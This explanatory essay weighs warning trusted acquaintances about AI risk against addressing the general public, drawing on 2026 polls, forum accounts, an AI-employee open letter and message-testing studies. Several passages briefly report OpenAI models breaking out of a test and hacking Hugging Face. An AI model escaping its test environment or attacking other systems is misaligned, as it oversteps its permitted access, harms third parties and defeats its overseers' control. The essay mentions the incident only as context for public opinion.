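# Warning about AI risk: people who already trust the speaker, or the general public?

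## What is being compared, and what counts as success

The campaigners in this debate use "AI risk" to mean the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe or human extinction. Newspapers also use the phrase for narrower harms, such as lost jobs or fake images. Roughly, the campaigners worry that companies will build systems more capable than people and fail to control them, or that someone will use such systems to do enormous harm. Some of the people who build the technology share these worries. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

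People who worry about AI risk try to persuade others because they can do little about it alone. Laws need support from legislators and voters, and research on making AI safe needs people willing to change jobs. Individuals have limited time and campaign groups have limited money, so both have to choose whom to address. Some advise starting with people who already respect you. Others would go straight to the whole public, and a third group thinks strangers can earn trust, or gain it through someone the audience already follows. Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing these approaches on AI risk, so most of the evidence comes from elections, health campaigns and other movements.

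### Two questions that often run together

"Talk to your friends" and "go public" differ in both the size of the audience and whether the audience already trusts the messenger. The messenger is the person who delivers the message, who may not have written it. Size and trust can vary separately, so there are four combinations.

| | The audience already trusts the messenger | The audience has no tie to the messenger |
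|---|---|---|
| **Narrow audience** | Someone explains her worry to a friend over dinner | A campaigner briefs a legislator he has never met |
| **Wide audience** | A video creator talks to her followers | An advertisement runs before a video |

Warm outreach means addressing people who already know and respect the messenger, as the friend and the creator do. Cold outreach means approaching selected people who have no such tie, as the campaign group ControlAI has done with legislators. Broad public outreach is meant for anyone and includes books, advertising, protest and media appearances. The creator is a mixed case, because if she passes on a campaign's message to followers who trust her, the campaign reaches a wide audience through a trusted intermediary.

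A dinner conversation and an advertisement differ in how much the listener trusts the speaker, but also in length, in whether the listener can ask questions, and in who is listening. If the conversation works better, trust may have little to do with it. A researcher could measure the effect of trust by having a friend and a stranger make the same request in the same way. Some experiments on voter turnout come close to this.

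Trust is also different from fame. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI are among the best-known people in the industry, and by mid-September 2026 all three had publicly supported pacing AI development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of that month, 74% of American adults said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Trust also depends on the subject. A friend who is sure of your honesty may still doubt your judgement about machine learning, and could easily trust an unfamiliar professor's judgement about it while doubting the professor's honesty.

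### From hearing to acting

To do any good, a warning has to reach someone, who then has to pay attention, believe it, act on it and, ideally, keep acting. People drop out at every step. A large advertising budget mostly helps the warning reach people. Prior trust could plausibly help with attention and belief, since people open messages from those they know and listen to them for longer. It is much less clear that trust also moves people from belief to action, because someone can accept that AI might end humanity and still do nothing about it.

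Campaigners often speak of "converting" people, but a conversion rate means little until they name the action. Ranked by what they typically cost the person, the usual ones are:

1. signing a petition or sharing a post, which takes a minute or two;
2. writing to a legislator, perhaps half an hour;
3. donating money;
4. joining a protest or volunteering regularly, which takes days and may mean some awkwardness with colleagues;
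5. changing career to work on the problem, which takes years and may involve a pay cut.

The order is rough, since a five-dollar gift takes most people less effort than a careful letter. Still, it helps prevent the common mistake of comparing one campaign's signature rate with another's career-change rate. The timing of the count also matters, because a person who signs in March may have forgotten the subject by June.

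### A formula, with invented numbers

For any one action, the effect of an outreach effort is:

*extra people acting = people targeted × share reached × rise in the probability of acting among those reached*

Only extra actions count, because some people would have written to their legislator without hearing from the campaign. The last term is therefore how likely people are to act after getting the message, minus how likely the same people would have been to act without it. It can be negative if the message discourages people from acting.

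All the numbers in this example are invented. Someone tries to talk to 10 friends, reaches 90% of them, and raises each one's chance of writing to a legislator by 10 percentage points. That gives 10 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.9 extra letter-writers. A campaign aims an advertisement at 10,000 strangers, 20% of them see it, and each viewer's chance of writing rises by 0.1 percentage points. That gives 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 2 extra letter-writers.

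| Invented case | Targeted | Reached | Rise among those reached | Rise averaged over all targeted | Extra people acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 10 | 90% | 10 points | 9 points | 0.9 |
| Strangers | 10,000 | 20% | 0.1 points | 0.02 points | 2 |

Per person reached, the friends respond a hundred times as strongly, but the advertisement still produces more letter-writers because it reaches so many more people. With these numbers, 4,500 strangers yield as many letter-writers as ten friends. Modest changes to the numbers can alter the result. If the conversations raise the friends' chance of acting by 25 points instead of 10, they yield 2.25 letter-writers, more than the advertisement does. If the advertisement's effect is half as large, it yields 1, and the two are about level. Nobody knows these quantities for AI risk nearly precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

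The comparison also depends on effort. If the ten conversations take ten hours, they produce 0.09 letter-writers an hour, and the advertisement does better only if the work and money it requires are equivalent to less than about 22 hours. The campaign can also buy another 10,000 views next month, while the person with ten friends has to go back to the same ten.

Experimenters have names for the two "rise" columns in the table. Suppose a campaign picks half of a list of 20,000 strangers at random and tries to show the advertisement only to them. It later receives 102 letters from that half and 100 from the other. The difference, 2 in 10,000 or 0.02 percentage points, is the intent-to-treat effect. It averages over everyone the campaign meant to contact, including the 8,000 who never saw the advertisement. Dividing it by the share reached (0.02 ÷ 0.2) gives 0.1 points, the effect among those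 contacted, which research papers usually call the complier average causal effect.

Directly comparing the 2,000 people who saw the advertisement with the 8,000 who did not would probably count prior interest in AI as an effect of the advertisement, because people who watch it to the end are likely to have cared more about AI to begin with. Randomly choosing whom to target avoids this selection effect. The division step works only if being on the target list changes nothing for people the message misses, and if the message does not leak to the untargeted half. Leaks are likely when friends talk to each other, and almost certain when the message is a bestselling book.

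The intent-to-treat effect is the right figure for a campaign that pays for everyone on its list, while the effect among those contacted shows whether a trusted voice is more persuasive once heard. One effect can easily be large and the other small in the same study.

The invented trial also shows why evidence on mass campaigns is hard to get. With about 100 letters in each half, chance alone would typically shift the difference by around 14, which would hide an effect of 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the campaign would need almost four million people in each half. The person with ten friends would notice if one of them wrote a letter, but without a comparison group she couldn't tell whether that friend would have written anyway.

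Finally, the formula counts people, but their actions differ in value. Two extra signatures on a petition that already has 100,000 may change nothing. One legislator who introduces a bill, or one good researcher who changes field, could matter more than everyone else counted. In principle, one could weight each action by its value, but there is no accepted way to compare a career with a thousand signatures. The count is therefore evidence of how persuasive a warning is, but only weak evidence of its impact.

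### Where American opinion stood in late 2026

How much someone's chance of acting rises depends on where they start, and American polls from 2026 give a fair picture of that starting point. Most people have heard of the subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 76% of adults surveyed in June and July said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

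Most also worry, at least in a general way. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. An Associated Press-NORC poll, described in the agency's report *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026), found that 64% say AI is developing too fast and about eight in ten want it kept under human control. Much of this worry has little to do with extinction. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes a continuing rise in concern among the young, much of it about jobs.

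On extinction itself the figures run from 17% to 73%, depending on the question:

- 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, September).
- 27% of registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 voters in late May and early June).
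- 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, a further 20% saw a significant risk and another 26% a moderate one (a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September, as The Blaze reported it).

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. A commenter in an older Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, pointed out that asking people how "concerned" they are mixes up how likely they think an outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance can reasonably be very concerned. The dates also differ, and the 27% comes from before the summer's news of OpenAI agents breaking out of a test and hacking another company. The safest reading is probably that a clear majority takes the possibility seriously, while a minority, perhaps between a sixth and a third, expects it to happen.

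The public worries more about people misusing AI than about losing control of it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gives the same ordering, though most respondents there worried about both. Concern also seems to be splitting along political lines. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it barely changed (45% and 44%).

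Concern about AI drops considerably when people have to rank it against other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. That put AI 11th of 16 issues, and respondents could call any number of them very important. When The Argument asked voters for their top two issues, only 6% picked AI.

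In that poll, 27% of voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 25% think so but don't rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who expect extinction and also rank AI in their top two. So roughly 7 in 100 of those who expect extinction put AI in their top two, against 5 or 6 in 100 of everyone else. Rounding could hide a somewhat wider gap, but on these numbers, people who think AI will probably end humanity are barely more likely to treat it as a priority. A campaign that only convinces more people of the danger may therefore do little to make AI a priority for them.

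Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, fits his account. Between early spring and summer, opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not change significantly. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported November exit polls in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Voting is a real action, but these votes are little evidence of concern about extinction, because earlier CBS polling had traced the opposition to worries about the environment and resources.

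Polls offer very little information on how many people have acted on AI risk. Annenberg's AI questions cover awareness, use, expected effects and regulation, but not whether the respondent has signed, written, donated or volunteered. The headline results of the other polls are also about opinions. The starting probability of acting therefore has to come from each trial's own comparison group.

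## The case for starting with people who already trust you

If many people already worry about AI but few treat it as a priority, one response is to focus less on how many people hear the warning and more on who delivers it.

Alex Turner, then a second-year doctoral student, raised this as a practical question in *Interpersonal Approaches for X-Risk Education*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. In his experience, much of the AI research community had still not heard of the alignment problem, which is roughly the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Someone had already compared several introductory articles, and they seemed to work about equally well. Turner therefore asked which social approaches get a friend to take alignment seriously with the least effort, and whether this is a good use of time at all.

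He wanted allies who would work hard on the problem, which is near the demanding end of the ranking of actions, close to a change of career. Professors and well-known researchers have more influence, but he expected them to be more dismissive. A good friend studying computer science or mathematics has less influence but would probably listen.

### Why friends look like the safer audience

Several replies were about risk. One commenter called raising awareness "high-variance", meaning it can go very well or very badly. A clumsy attempt can make the cause look like something only cranks worry about, an impression that could be extremely hard to undo. The commenter also brought up "idea inoculation", the notion that people who first meet a weak version of an argument become resistant to better versions later. One rule of thumb from the discussion was that people should feel free to talk to their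 close friends, which will probably do little harm, but should be very hesitant to approach large communities or the general public.

This argument is about the spread of possible outcomes rather than the average. Suppose a pitch goes well four times in five, gaining one unit of goodwill per listener, and badly one time in five, losing two units per listener. Separate conversations with 100 people gain 40 units on average (80 won, 40 lost), and if each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of a net loss is well under 1%. One speech to the same 100 people has the same average gain but a one in five chance of losing 200 units.

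Since the averages are equal, the case for talking separately needs a further reason to fear the bad outcome, which is the claim that the damage is hard to undo. High variance would be attractive if campaigners could try many messages, drop the failures and repeat the best. Separate conversations also let the speaker learn from the first few and do better in the rest, an advantage the example leaves out.

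The argument weakens if the conversations aren't independent. A hundred people who use the same bad pitch will all fail, and listeners in the same department talk to each other. The argument was also stronger when few people had any view of AI risk and one embarrassing campaign could fix the first impression. That is much less true now that most American adults have heard of the subject. The commenters were also reasoning about what could go wrong, without evidence that public campaigns do backfire.

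Turner agreed that outreach could go wrong but thought too few people were doing it. He suggested that many people doing it fairly well might achieve more than a few doing it superbly. He was less sure it was worth the time, because if most friends are very unlikely to respond, those hours might be better spent working on the problem directly.

Another worry was that too much success would make AI safety prestigious. Some people would then join for the prestige, and the field would have to screen them out. At the time, the difficulty of learning enough to care served as the screen. Recruiting through friends doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since people also join things to please their friends, but someone who knows the newcomer can at least judge their motives.

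### What a prior tie might add

Lower risk is a weak reason to start with friends unless they are also more likely to act than other people. They might be, for five plausible reasons, some of which depend on friendship much more than others.

The simplest argument is that people give friends their time. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) described conversations he had during his master's degree and doctorate, many of them in Tübingen, Germany. Many of the conversations reached the subject of extinction, but only after about half an hour of back and forth, which is more time than any advertisement gets. But many of his listeners were not friends. He and a colleague stood beside a poster inviting questions at two events with roughly 150 and 200 doctoral students, so sharing a profession was apparently enough to get a hearing.

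The next advantage is credibility. Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone has to decide whether the speaker is sincere and sane before it makes sense to weigh the argument, and a friend has years of evidence on both. Strangers can face strong suspicion. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared it to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Hobbhahn made a similar comparison between being pressured to agree and being visited by Jehovah's Witnesses. Friendship probably softens the suspicion, though a friend may still be trying to recruit the listener.

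A friend's credibility also has limits on technical questions. Hobbhahn found that doctoral students and more senior researchers tended to take papers seriously, even ones that hadn't been peer reviewed, but not blog posts. So a friend may get someone to look at the evidence, but that person will then judge it by where it comes from.

Two people who expect to meet again are also accountable to each other. A colleague has a reason to believe your warning because she knows you will have to face her if she finds out you exaggerated. In turn, if she promises to read a chapter or write to a legislator, she can expect you to ask about it next week. Accountability is the mechanism that bears most directly on the gap between believing a warning and acting on it, but it also has the least evidence, since it rests on a plausible guess about how people behave.

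A messenger who knows the listener can fit the argument to that person. Hobbhahn tailored his suggestions to each person's research field. He suggested that people who trained AI through rewards study how to design the rewards well, and that people who worked on neural networks study what happens inside them, a field called interpretability. He found that concrete options close to a person's current research were always the most helpful. A faculty member who replied to him had talked to some 30 to 50 colleagues over six years and adjusted for politics instead. Left-leaning academics often responded more to arguments about bias, unemployment and concentrated power, and libertarians to arguments about censorship and military misuse. Conservatives were often surprisingly open to arguments about extinction.

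The last advantage is being able to answer objections. Some of the people Hobbhahn met thought "AI safety" meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Many felt strongly that AI is just a tool and will do what we want. He could usually clear up confusion about the term quickly, because he could hear what the listener had understood. Their questions also helped him notice steps he had skipped in his own reasoning. But this advantage comes from conversation and doesn't require friendship. A patient stranger can also answer questions, and can find out someone's field or politics by asking.

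None of these advantages makes it easier to do what the speaker asks. The academics in Hobbhahn's account knew that they needed publications to keep their careers, and that other academics might not take work on AI safety seriously. A friend could convince them of the danger without solving either problem. Hobbhahn found that people often cared most about seeing a way to combine safety work with an academic career.

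### What people who tried it report

Turner's own story doesn't fit his proposal well, because no friend persuaded him. He came across *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and went on to read Yudkowsky's essays. He then read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI. Shorter pieces had convinced him that the problem was serious, but he felt that he personally had to act only after the book made him think about it for an extended period. One commenter thought this was fairly typical of the most promising people who had started working on alignment in the previous five years.

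Anyone could come across those works, and much of the practical advice in the thread was also about what to give a friend to read. One commenter favoured the fan fiction followed by the essays, arguing that a way of thinking matters more than the particular problem. Another found that the fan fiction put many people off, so he preferred to mention his own work and then recommend *Superintelligence* to anyone who pressed for details. Turner doubted that would have worked on him, because a year earlier he would have got stuck on the unfamiliar words. He had given his younger brother a specially printed set of the fan fiction, but thought this too expensive, and probably too strange, to do for people he knew less well.

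On this evidence, a friend may help mainly by getting someone to open a book, with most of the persuasion coming from reading it. That would still be valuable, since most people never open it. But someone has to write the books, which means writing for strangers.

Hobbhahn's account is the most detailed of these reports. He counted between 100 and 200 conversations, depending on the definition, including short chats, poster sessions, group meetings and invited talks. Most of the people he talked to were doctoral students. They were more open than he had expected, often acknowledging the problem and asking how they could contribute. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, while researchers past the doctorate, including professors, were the most dismissive, as Turner had predicted. Hobbhahn warned that he had talked to only a few professors, and some of them were intrigued.

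People took Hobbhahn less seriously when he started with extinction, and they found the topic more interesting when he started with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to understand the inner workings of a neural network. One commenter objected that this approach would leave misunderstandings about AI safety in place. Hobbhahn replied that he was fine with discussing extinction and only advised against starting with it.

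Even people who agreed that the problem was very big and knew they could contribute rarely changed what they did after talking with Hobbhahn. Many preferred to describe their existing research as safety work. He knows of people who entered the field because of these conversations, but he doesn't say how many. He eventually stopped trying to convince people and instead explained why some researchers work on the problem, then pointed out accessible ways to get involved.

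In an update about a year later, he wrote that he was talking more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and found them much more receptive. More of them than he had expected began to spread the message or meaningfully changed their actions, though he put the share at "probably still less than 1 in 10". That is a guess, and it combines people who only passed the message on with people who did something harder. It also includes people who would have acted anyway. Still, it suggests that the ten-point rise among friends in the earlier invented example was optimistic, at least for actions that take effort.

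Counting only conversions probably understates the value of the conversations. Academics who never change field still review papers, influence funding and teach students, so it helps if they regard AI safety as reasonable. Hobbhahn, who had started out approaching strangers, also became known in some European circles as "the AI safety guy", and curious people who were already willing to listen began contacting him.

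Other reports from 2022 were less encouraging. In a LessWrong thread started by the user Verden, one contributor found that the only physicists who took any steps already had ties to LessWrong or to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good. Others described social penalties at work and friends who were already set on a career. If the physicists are typical, conversations mostly influence people who were already close to acting, and who your friends are matters more than how well you argue.

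All of these are self-selected anecdotes. People who gave up after one bad conversation are unlikely to write a post about it, while those who enjoy such conversations have more of them to report. The listeners selected themselves too, because a student who walks up to a poster about AI safety is already curious. Friends and colleagues have a particular reason to be polite, so a nod over lunch may mean agreement or just a wish to change the subject, and the person who made the pitch will have trouble telling which. None of the reports has a comparison group, so they are more useful for finding out what goes wrong in such conversations than for estimating how often they work.

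### The open letter inside the companies

Four years after those reports of penalties at work, a large number of AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter released in late July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. One copy lists 1,171 signers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the number above 1,200 two days after the launch.

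The petition gathered at least some of its signatures inside the companies. Before the launch, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were circulating it, and it was also reaching staff at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says they helped organise it.

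The timing suggests that many of the signatures came through internal circulation. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on the evening of the launch had 1,134 signers. A day later the count was 1,224, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Most people therefore signed before the news coverage had spread far, although some could have signed in the first hours after the launch.

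Colleagues did pass the letter around, but it isn't clear from the reporting whether they persuaded anyone. It's also unclear whether more employees got the letter from a trusted teammate, which is warm outreach, or saw it in a channel with thousands of members, which is closer to a broadcast.

The letter's momentum also has several good explanations that don't involve persuasion by colleagues. Metz and Ghaffary point out in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the letter came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. Axios attributed the momentum to a summer of extraordinary and unsettling leaps in what AI could do. Some signers gave similar reasons. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still shocked him.

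The letter's wording also allowed people with quite different beliefs to sign. As thezvi pointed out, the signers asked for preparation rather than a slowdown now, used the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human existence. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI risk, complained that the letter understated the danger. Like Hobbhahn with his technical openings, the organisers gained a wider hearing by saying less about extinction, but this also makes a signature weak evidence that the signer expects a catastrophe.

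Signing was also probably less risky than speaking up at work had been in 2022. Amodei's name was on the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic responded with supportive public statements. People who signed while the petition was still circulating took a greater risk, since they may not have known that their employers would support it. Of the 1,134 signers on the launch-day list, 267, almost a quarter, were anonymous. A few may simply value their privacy, but at least some were probably worried about their jobs.

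The signers were also a small minority. thezvi reproduced a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share signing | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

In total, about 4% of employees signed the letter. The headcounts are rough, and some employees may never have seen the letter, so the share who declined to sign is unknown. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

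Anthropic's rate was about three times OpenAI's and five times Google's. Its chief executive's signature may have encouraged others, or the petition may have reached more of its staff. People who worry about AI risk may also be more likely to work there. In that case the letter mostly reached people who were already concerned, much as the physicists who acted in 2022 already had ties to the cause. A colleague who forwards a petition to someone already worried doesn't need to change that person's mind. The letter would still count as a success by the formula for extra people acting, provided the signers would not otherwise have spoken up.

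## The case for addressing the whole public

The people who signed the July letter worked at AI companies, and most of the people Hobbhahn talked to were researchers. Campaigners who want to address everyone point out how small such circles are. Even if every campaigner had 200 conversations, the top of Hobbhahn's range, reaching 1% of American adults would take more than 13,000 campaigners, with no two talking to the same person. In practice they would talk to many of the same people, because people who worry about AI risk tend to know each other and to have friends with similar jobs and opinions.

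*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), a LessWrong post, argues for turning to the public. It distinguishes persuasion, which changes what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to beliefs they already hold. Persuasion supposedly works badly on people who know a subject well, and best on people hearing about it for the first time. By 2025, machine learning researchers, American policymakers and people who argue about AI online had heard the case many times, so campaigners had probably already convinced nearly everyone in those groups they ever would. The general public was much larger, had votes, and had barely heard the argument. Many people still thought of AI as a chatbot, and assumed that programmers had written it entirely by hand and understood how it worked.

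The claim about insiders now looks too strong. One commenter objected at the time that machine learning researchers change their minds on these questions constantly. The contributor expected nothing short of a catastrophe with mass deaths to move the remaining sceptics, yet the following year more than 1,100 company employees asked their government to prepare for a slowdown. (Many of them may have been worried all along.)

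Other advocates agree that too few people do this work but would choose a different audience. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If so few people make the decisions, briefing them seems more direct than persuading millions of voters. The usual reply is that politicians spend little effort on subjects their voters never raise. But this makes the public's influence indirect, because a campaign has to change what people think or do, and that change then has to alter what governments do.

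Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks campaigners also hurt their case by being timid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that when speakers seem embarrassed by their worry, listeners treat it as shameful too. His main evidence was the response to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies. Most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some officials praised the book privately.

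The response was much better among prominent people to whom Soares or Yudkowsky had a faint tie, such as a friend who grew up with the son of a well-connected economist. Almost everyone reacted positively, and most endorsed the book. Soares concluded that people are ready for blunt talk about AI. But the same blunt book did worse among people with no tie to either of them, so his account also supports the view that even a weak personal connection gets people to open a book.

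Soares advised the people drafting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary business regulation because it never made the danger plain, but he admitted that the episode fitted both explanations.

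### What a talk or a short text can change

The most direct evidence on warnings about AI risk comes from a talk at Harvard in March 2026 that was based on the book. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

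The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer twice. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. Respondents picked one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could not fall between 50% and 70%. The less people had already heard about the subject, the more likely they were to raise their estimate.

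| Had already heard about the risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern fits the idea that persuasion works best on newcomers, but it rests on nine people in the top row who raised their estimate and two in the bottom row who lowered it. The audience had also chosen to attend and was already much more worried than most people. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question.

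There was no comparison group, and people answered the second survey right after hearing the argument, when some may have felt they ought to sound convinced. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the rise among the rest overstates its effect. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper. The study is still useful because the audience heard objections and answered anonymously, but it measured only what people believed that evening, not whether they acted on it.

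An hour-long event is a lot to ask of the general public, so it matters whether something much shorter can work. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement around AI safety, tested this with 100 Americans. Each read one of four short texts, which took about three minutes on average. Afterward, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

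Wilson took this to confirm that public views are highly movable, but his design can't show that much. He asked people to judge their own change after reading a persuasive text, which encourages them to report one, and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. He also cited an effect size of 0.228 as evidence of a moderate shift in concern, but that statistic (Cohen's f) measures how much results differed between the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed people. The differences between the texts were also small enough to be due to chance.

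Twenty of Wilson's readers were friends and family, and the other 80 were strangers he paid through a recruitment site. His main figures combine the two groups, so they don't show whether his friends responded more strongly. In conversation, he had found it surprisingly hard to get friends and relatives to take catastrophic risks seriously. The paid readers cost him $125.71, or about $1.57 each. That is cheap, but Wilson's readers had agreed to read, while people who see a campaign's advertisement can ignore it.

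A more careful study found a narrower effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. To check that reading could change anyone's view at all, the researchers gave one group excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. They surveyed these readers before and after, and kept the 97 who passed a comprehension test. The readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative, and had less faith in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, perhaps partly because the researchers asked different questions about this before and after. Even so, campaigners who write about catastrophe can make people dislike AI in general without clearly convincing them of the particular danger described.

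### Which dangers move people

If most people have a few minutes at best, campaigners have to decide which danger to mention first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue against starting with extinction. They say people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives.

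The paper's evidence comes from two studies. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among the problems people named, below war, climate change and unemployment. But 60% were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The paper also cites various polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, so the public seems to worry about that at least as much as about work.

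The ranking of messages comes from an October 2025 test with 1,063 people in the United States. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each participant saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24.

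This method is good at ranking messages but can't show how well any of them works. Suppose the six themes would get 30, 28, 26, 24, 22 and 20 readers in a hundred to sign a petition. The ranking would look much the same if the numbers were 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Participants also only had to choose between sentences, not act on them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the winning theme might produce few letters to legislators.

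A randomised trial in Britain supports the same conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after survey, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, but they measured only what people said they would do.

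One explanation is that people need to think extinction quite likely before they make preventing it their top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people want society to spend far more on preventing extinction. But the median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, and people thought the chance would have to be much higher before prevention became the top priority. If this explanation is right, a six-point rise like the one at Harvard may not change what most people do.

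Alternatively, extinction may be a bad subject for short messages but a better one for long ones. Job losses need almost no explanation, whereas Alex Turner felt he had to act only after reading a whole book. In the discussion of *The Sorry State*, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about such dangers, said the group's own research found clearly larger effects from longer media items. A campaign could therefore open with jobs or children and bring in extinction later.

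Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups of conservatives and liberals reacted to a script about AI. The script started with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved towards catastrophe. The researchers played it in late July and again in August 2026, while participants turned a dial to show their reactions moment by moment.

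In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August the researchers replaced the three men with the story of OpenAI's models breaking out of a test and hacking Hugging Face. Participants now found catastrophic risk much more plausible, and many were horrified. The researchers credit the story, though they had also changed other parts of the script, including by admitting openly that the danger sounds like science fiction. Focus groups are also too small to show how many people would respond this way. But if the result holds, a concrete event can partly replace a trusted messenger, because listeners no longer have to take an executive's word for it.

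### What campaigns have counted so far

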